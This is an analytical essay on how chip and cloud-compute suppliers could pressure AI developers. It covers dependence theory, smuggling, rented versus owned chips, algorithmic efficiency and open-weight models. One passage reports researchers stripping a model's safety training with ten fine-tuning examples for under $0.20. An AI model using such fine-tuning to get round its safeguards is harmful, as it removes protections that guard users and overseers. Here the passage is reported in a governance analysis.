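Pfeffer and Salancik's idea of interdependence combined two things that Casciaro and Piskorski measured separately in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption* (2005). Power imbalance is the difference between how much each side depends on the other, and mutual dependence is the sum of those two dependences.

Suppose a customer's dependence on its supplier is 9 out of 10 and the supplier's dependence on the customer is 3. The imbalance is 6 and the mutual dependence is 12. If the scores were 6 and 0, the imbalance would still be 6, but the supplier could cut off the customer without losing anything.

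Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely. Davis and Cobb explain that a powerful company has little reason to merge with one that depends on it, because it would give up its advantage. A supplier with more power than its customer may therefore stay separate and remain free to cut the customer off. Companies that depend heavily on each other tend to form close ties, and a coercer then has trouble separating them.

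### Other sources of computing power

AI chips come close to meeting the condition about control. A few companies dominate several steps in making them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain as highly inelastic, meaning that output responds slowly even when buyers offer more money. TSMC manufactures advanced chips for competing designers, so a customer that switches designers often still depends on TSMC.

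China is the most likely source of a full alternative. Jeffrey Kessler, then head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but warned that China was catching up quickly. In May 2026 Tan still described a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export, so a data centre in Malaysia that lost its American supply might have struggled to replace it.

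Smugglers are another source of chips. Gomes describes an American case against a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or roughly 5,300 chips at about $30,000 each. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If a large training run needs 10,000 chips, the lowest figure would be enough for one run at a time and the middle figure for fourteen. Nobody knows the real number well enough to say how much of the lost supply smuggling replaces.

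A customer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them. It could replace 10,000 chips with 30,000 that are a third as fast and get the same peak performance, but electricity and networking would cost more. Gomes cites this as a likely response to controls.

Tan thinks American leverage over China is waning. China showed little enthusiasm for the offer of Nvidia's H200 chip and was reportedly considering its own limits on chip imports. A government that wants to escape foreign pressure can thus deliberately reduce its companies' demand for the resource, even before it has a good substitute.

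The supplier must also be free to refuse. Jaquette points out in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power* that all organisations need electricity, but an electricity company can't simply refuse to sell it to one of them. (Thailand could do so because its government ordered the cut.) Cloud companies are freer, but their contracts can be long. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years. A provider that breaks such a contract as a favour to a coercer may owe damages, but a legal order could excuse the breach.

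### Owned chips and rented chips

Oil disappears when a customer burns it. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and a country with 90 days of stock and no deliveries has to cut consumption or run out. A chip that trains a model today can train another one tomorrow. After a seller stops deliveries, the number of chips a customer still has is

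N × (1 − f)^t

where N is the number it owned at the start, f is the share that fails each year and t is the number of years. If the customer owns 10,000 chips and loses 5 percent a year, it will still have about 8,600 after three years.

Companies usually replace chips because better ones exist. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The companies base these periods on how long they expect the equipment to be worth using, not how long it will run. A customer that can't buy newer chips has good reason to keep its old ones much longer. The seller could also withhold repairs and software updates, but the customer could take spare parts from broken machines.

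A supplier that rents out compute can threaten a customer with a much larger loss than one that sells chips. Suppose two developers each use 10,000 chips and plan to add 5,000 next year. One owns its chips, so if the seller stops deliveries, the developer loses the 5,000 it planned to buy. The other rents, so if the provider closes its account, the developer immediately loses the 10,000 it already uses, as well as the 5,000 it planned to add.

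Suddenly cutting off a developer's computing may not destroy a half-finished model. Developers regularly save copies during training so they can restart after a fault. A developer that rents its chips and has stored its latest copy elsewhere can continue with another provider, although finding thousands of available chips could take months.

Tan gives two examples of rental on very different scales. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. Tan considers these enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, 45 times the capacity at which the American cloud rule of November 2026 begins to apply. The Japanese provider had much more revenue at stake than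 the Indonesian data centre, so a coercer would have to threaten it with a correspondingly larger loss.

One argument against cloud controls is that Washington can cut off access, as Tan puts it, "only once". But the threat of a cut-off can weaken even if nobody carries it out, because renters who fear it have a reason to buy or smuggle chips, which no cloud company can switch off.

Owned and rented chips are also substitutes, so blocking rentals would make conditional chip sales a stronger bargaining tool, as Tan notes. Likewise, a threat to end rentals is weak against a customer that can buy the chips.

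### Suppliers that depend on their customers

Nvidia reported that two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Direct customers can be server makers that sell on to cloud companies, so this figure doesn't show who finally used the chips. But losing just a few large orders would hurt Nvidia badly, because even when chips are scarce, it would struggle to replace a buyer that takes a fifth of its output.

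Cloud companies also own parts of the developers they supply. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google also owns shares in Anthropic.

These stakes raise the cost of a cut-off to the supplier (R in the supplier's condition). Suppose a provider earns a profit of 20 from a developer and owns 27 percent of it, and that losing the provider's compute would reduce the developer's value by 100. The provider would then lose 47 by cutting the developer off, 20 in profit and 27 on its shares. An expected punishment of 30 would be enough to make a provider without shares drop the developer, but it would not be enough for this provider.

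Amazon, Google and Microsoft also make their own AI models, which gives them a reason to want a competitor gone and may make them easier to recruit. If the provider expected to win business worth 20 from the developer's former users, R would fall from 47 to 27 and the punishment of 30 would be enough again. But the developer would have good reason to doubt that a competing supplier wanted it back, so a promise to restore supply would be harder to believe.

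Google owns its data centres, as several large developers do, and also designs the AI chips on which it trains its Gemini models. A coercer trying to restrict Google's supply would therefore have to go further up the supply chain, most obviously to TSMC. That would be far more drastic than asking a cloud company to close an account, because TSMC's customers include much of the electronics industry.

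Davis and Cobb rank the ways a company can manage its dependence by how much they constrain it. Finding other suppliers constrains it least, followed by alliances and board seats, and a merger constrains it most. AI companies use several of these at once. In October 2025 AMD, a rival of Nvidia, agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips and AMD met other targets. The deal gave AMD a large customer and gave OpenAI a supplier with a strong interest in keeping its business.

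Research on other industries suggests that close ties would make such suppliers reluctant enforcers. Gulati and Sytch (2007) found that two American car makers did better in relationships with parts suppliers where both sides depended heavily on each other, partly because car maker and supplier worked together more and exchanged better information. They also cite a study of American furniture dealers in which powerful suppliers were much less likely to impose their wishes on dealers they had close relationships with.

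If AI suppliers behave similarly, a close supplier will know more about what its customer is doing but be less willing to punish it. A coercer may then get more from a close supplier by asking it for information than by asking it to end supply. The evidence is only suggestive, because car parts and furniture are very different from AI chips.

Countries also depend on each other. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies mostly owned by restricted Chinese firms. China responded to this and to American tariffs with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. The two governments then suspended the measures for a year. Tan puts China's share of the world's magnet manufacturing at 93 percent and notes that American weapons makers need the magnets.

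China had a resource that the coercer needed, so its case does not meet Pfeffer and Salancik's fifth condition. A Chinese AI company has no such leverage by itself, but it can benefit from its government's, just as Washington gains leverage from American chip sellers.

### Models that outlast the supply

A developer that loses its compute keeps the models it has already trained. A chip is a physical object that only one group can have at a time, whereas people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models and still keep them. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for controlling chips on this difference.

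Timing matters much more with AI computing than with oil. Cutting off a developer's computing before training may prevent a dangerous model, but a week after training the developer already has the model's weights, a file it can copy. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model it claimed could rival leading American ones, although American export controls restricted the chips it could buy. Later pressure on DeepSeek's suppliers could not have taken R1 back from people who had downloaded it.

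Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Engineers can reduce the hardware needed further by storing each weight with fewer bits, a method called quantisation. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough to fit in the memory of an expensive desktop computer. The smaller version usually performs somewhat worse.

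To show how cheaply people can remove safeguards, Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers overcame a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to a closed OpenAI model through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI can close the account of anyone it catches doing this, but nobody can cut off access for someone who has retrained a downloaded model at home.

AI systems of a given ability quickly become cheaper to use. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by around 30 percent a year, which explains only a 1.4-fold annual drop. The rest came from smaller models, better software and probably lower profit margins.

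The number of chips still matters when the harm comes from doing something many times. Suppose one chip can hold 50 conversations at once. A criminal group that wants to run 100,000 scam conversations at once would need 2,000 chips, and a cloud company might notice. Someone who wants help with a single weapon design would need only one chip, and might already own it. Sastry and colleagues list specialised models that need little compute among the weaknesses of their approach, and advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

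### How quickly a shortage wears off

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a country to make a bomb. That figure doesn't shrink much from year to year, but the computing needed for a given AI capability falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train models.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a language model of a given quality halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. An eight-month halving time is close to a threefold fall each year.

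Suppose a capability needs 9,000 chips when the cut-off begins, and a customer has 4,000. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the wait in months is

12 × ln(chips needed ÷ chips held) ÷ ln 3

which comes to about nine months. Chip failures hardly matter over such a short time. If the customer lost chips at a rate of 5 percent a year, it would wait about two weeks longer.

| Chips the customer holds | Wait if the requirement halves every 5 months | Wait if it falls threefold a year | Wait if it halves every 14 months |
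|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 1,000 | 16 months | 24 months | 44 months |
| 100 | 32 months | 49 months | 91 months |

The customer may be able to train for longer on fewer chips instead of waiting for better methods. If the capability takes 9,000 chips three months to train, 4,000 chips can do the same work in just under seven months. A shortage stops the customer only if the customer can't wait the extra time, or if the model won't run efficiently on fewer chips.

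A shortage that wears off also weakens compellence. In the customer's condition, s is the share of its supply that it can replace, which here can be taken as the share of the needed chips that it already has. The other numbers come from the first row of the earlier table. At the cut-off, s is 0.44 and the left side of the condition is 39. This exceeds the 30 that the harmful conduct is worth, so the customer complies. Three months later, it needs only about 6,800 chips, s has risen to 0.58 and the left side has fallen to 29, so it refuses. If the customer can predict this, it has a reason to refuse from the start and endure a few bad months.

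These calculations assume that better methods reach the customer. Companies keep some of them secret, and a developer with few chips can run fewer experiments to develop its own. But some important advances have needed no extra hardware. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as people already had.

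A customer that can't train the model may be able to download one like it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. At that lag, the customer in the example could download a similar model six months before its own 4,000 chips were enough to train one. But the estimate is an average across general tests, and a developer might not publish a model with an especially dangerous skill, which could delay the customer more than losing its supplier would.

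### Developers that always need more chips

All of this concerns a fixed capability, such as being able to help someone make a particular weapon. A leading AI company wants to stay ahead of its competitors, so its need for computing keeps growing. Belfield notes that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and he expected another 10,000-fold increase to be possible by 2030. Counting from GPT-4's release in 2023, the computing used for training would grow about 3.7-fold a year.

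A company that can't get new chips still benefits from better methods, but it can still fall far behind a competitor that keeps adding chips. If better methods make its chips three times as productive each year, the company can do the equivalent of three times as much training after one year and nine times as much after two. A competitor that makes the same gains and also increases its computing power 3.7-fold a year can do 11 times as much after one year and 123 times as much after two.

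A developer with millions of users would also have trouble serving them if it lost its rented compute, because it needs chips every hour of the day to answer their requests. Its income would stop at once, while its staff and lenders would still expect payment. Such a company meets Pfeffer and Salancik's last condition, since it wants to survive. A small group that wants to use a model for one attack may not care whether the group still exists next year.

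Leading developers resemble oil importers much more than small users do, because they need regular deliveries, are few enough to monitor, and have a lot to lose. Supplier pressure suits demands about what these companies train next, but it is poorly suited to stopping people from using existing models.

Belfield acknowledges that his case for controlling chips would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved dramatically, or if developers learned to spread training across many separate sites. Any of these changes would make large groups of chips less necessary. If one developer found a way to rely less on them, others could copy it.

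A nuclear power reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months before it needs refuelling, so a fuel cut-off takes effect slowly, as with chips, but the operator eventually has to buy more, as with oil.

| Resource | Can the customer replace it? | Can it build up a stock? | Can the supplier take it back? | Does having less of it limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Often, by paying other sellers more | Yes, usually for months | No, but the stock runs out | Mainly where the harm itself uses a lot of fuel |
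| Nuclear fuel | With difficulty, since few companies make it and reactors need particular designs | Yes, for years | Rarely, but reactors need refuelling | Yes, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of suitable material |
| Owned chips | Partly, with smuggled, older or Chinese chips | Yes, and use doesn't exhaust it | No, unless the chip needs a renewable licence | Yes for the next frontier model, hardly for running small existing ones |
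| Rented compute | Yes, unless other providers apply the same conditions | No, though the customer can keep the models it trains | Yes, within minutes | Yes for new training and large-scale use, but not for models already downloaded |
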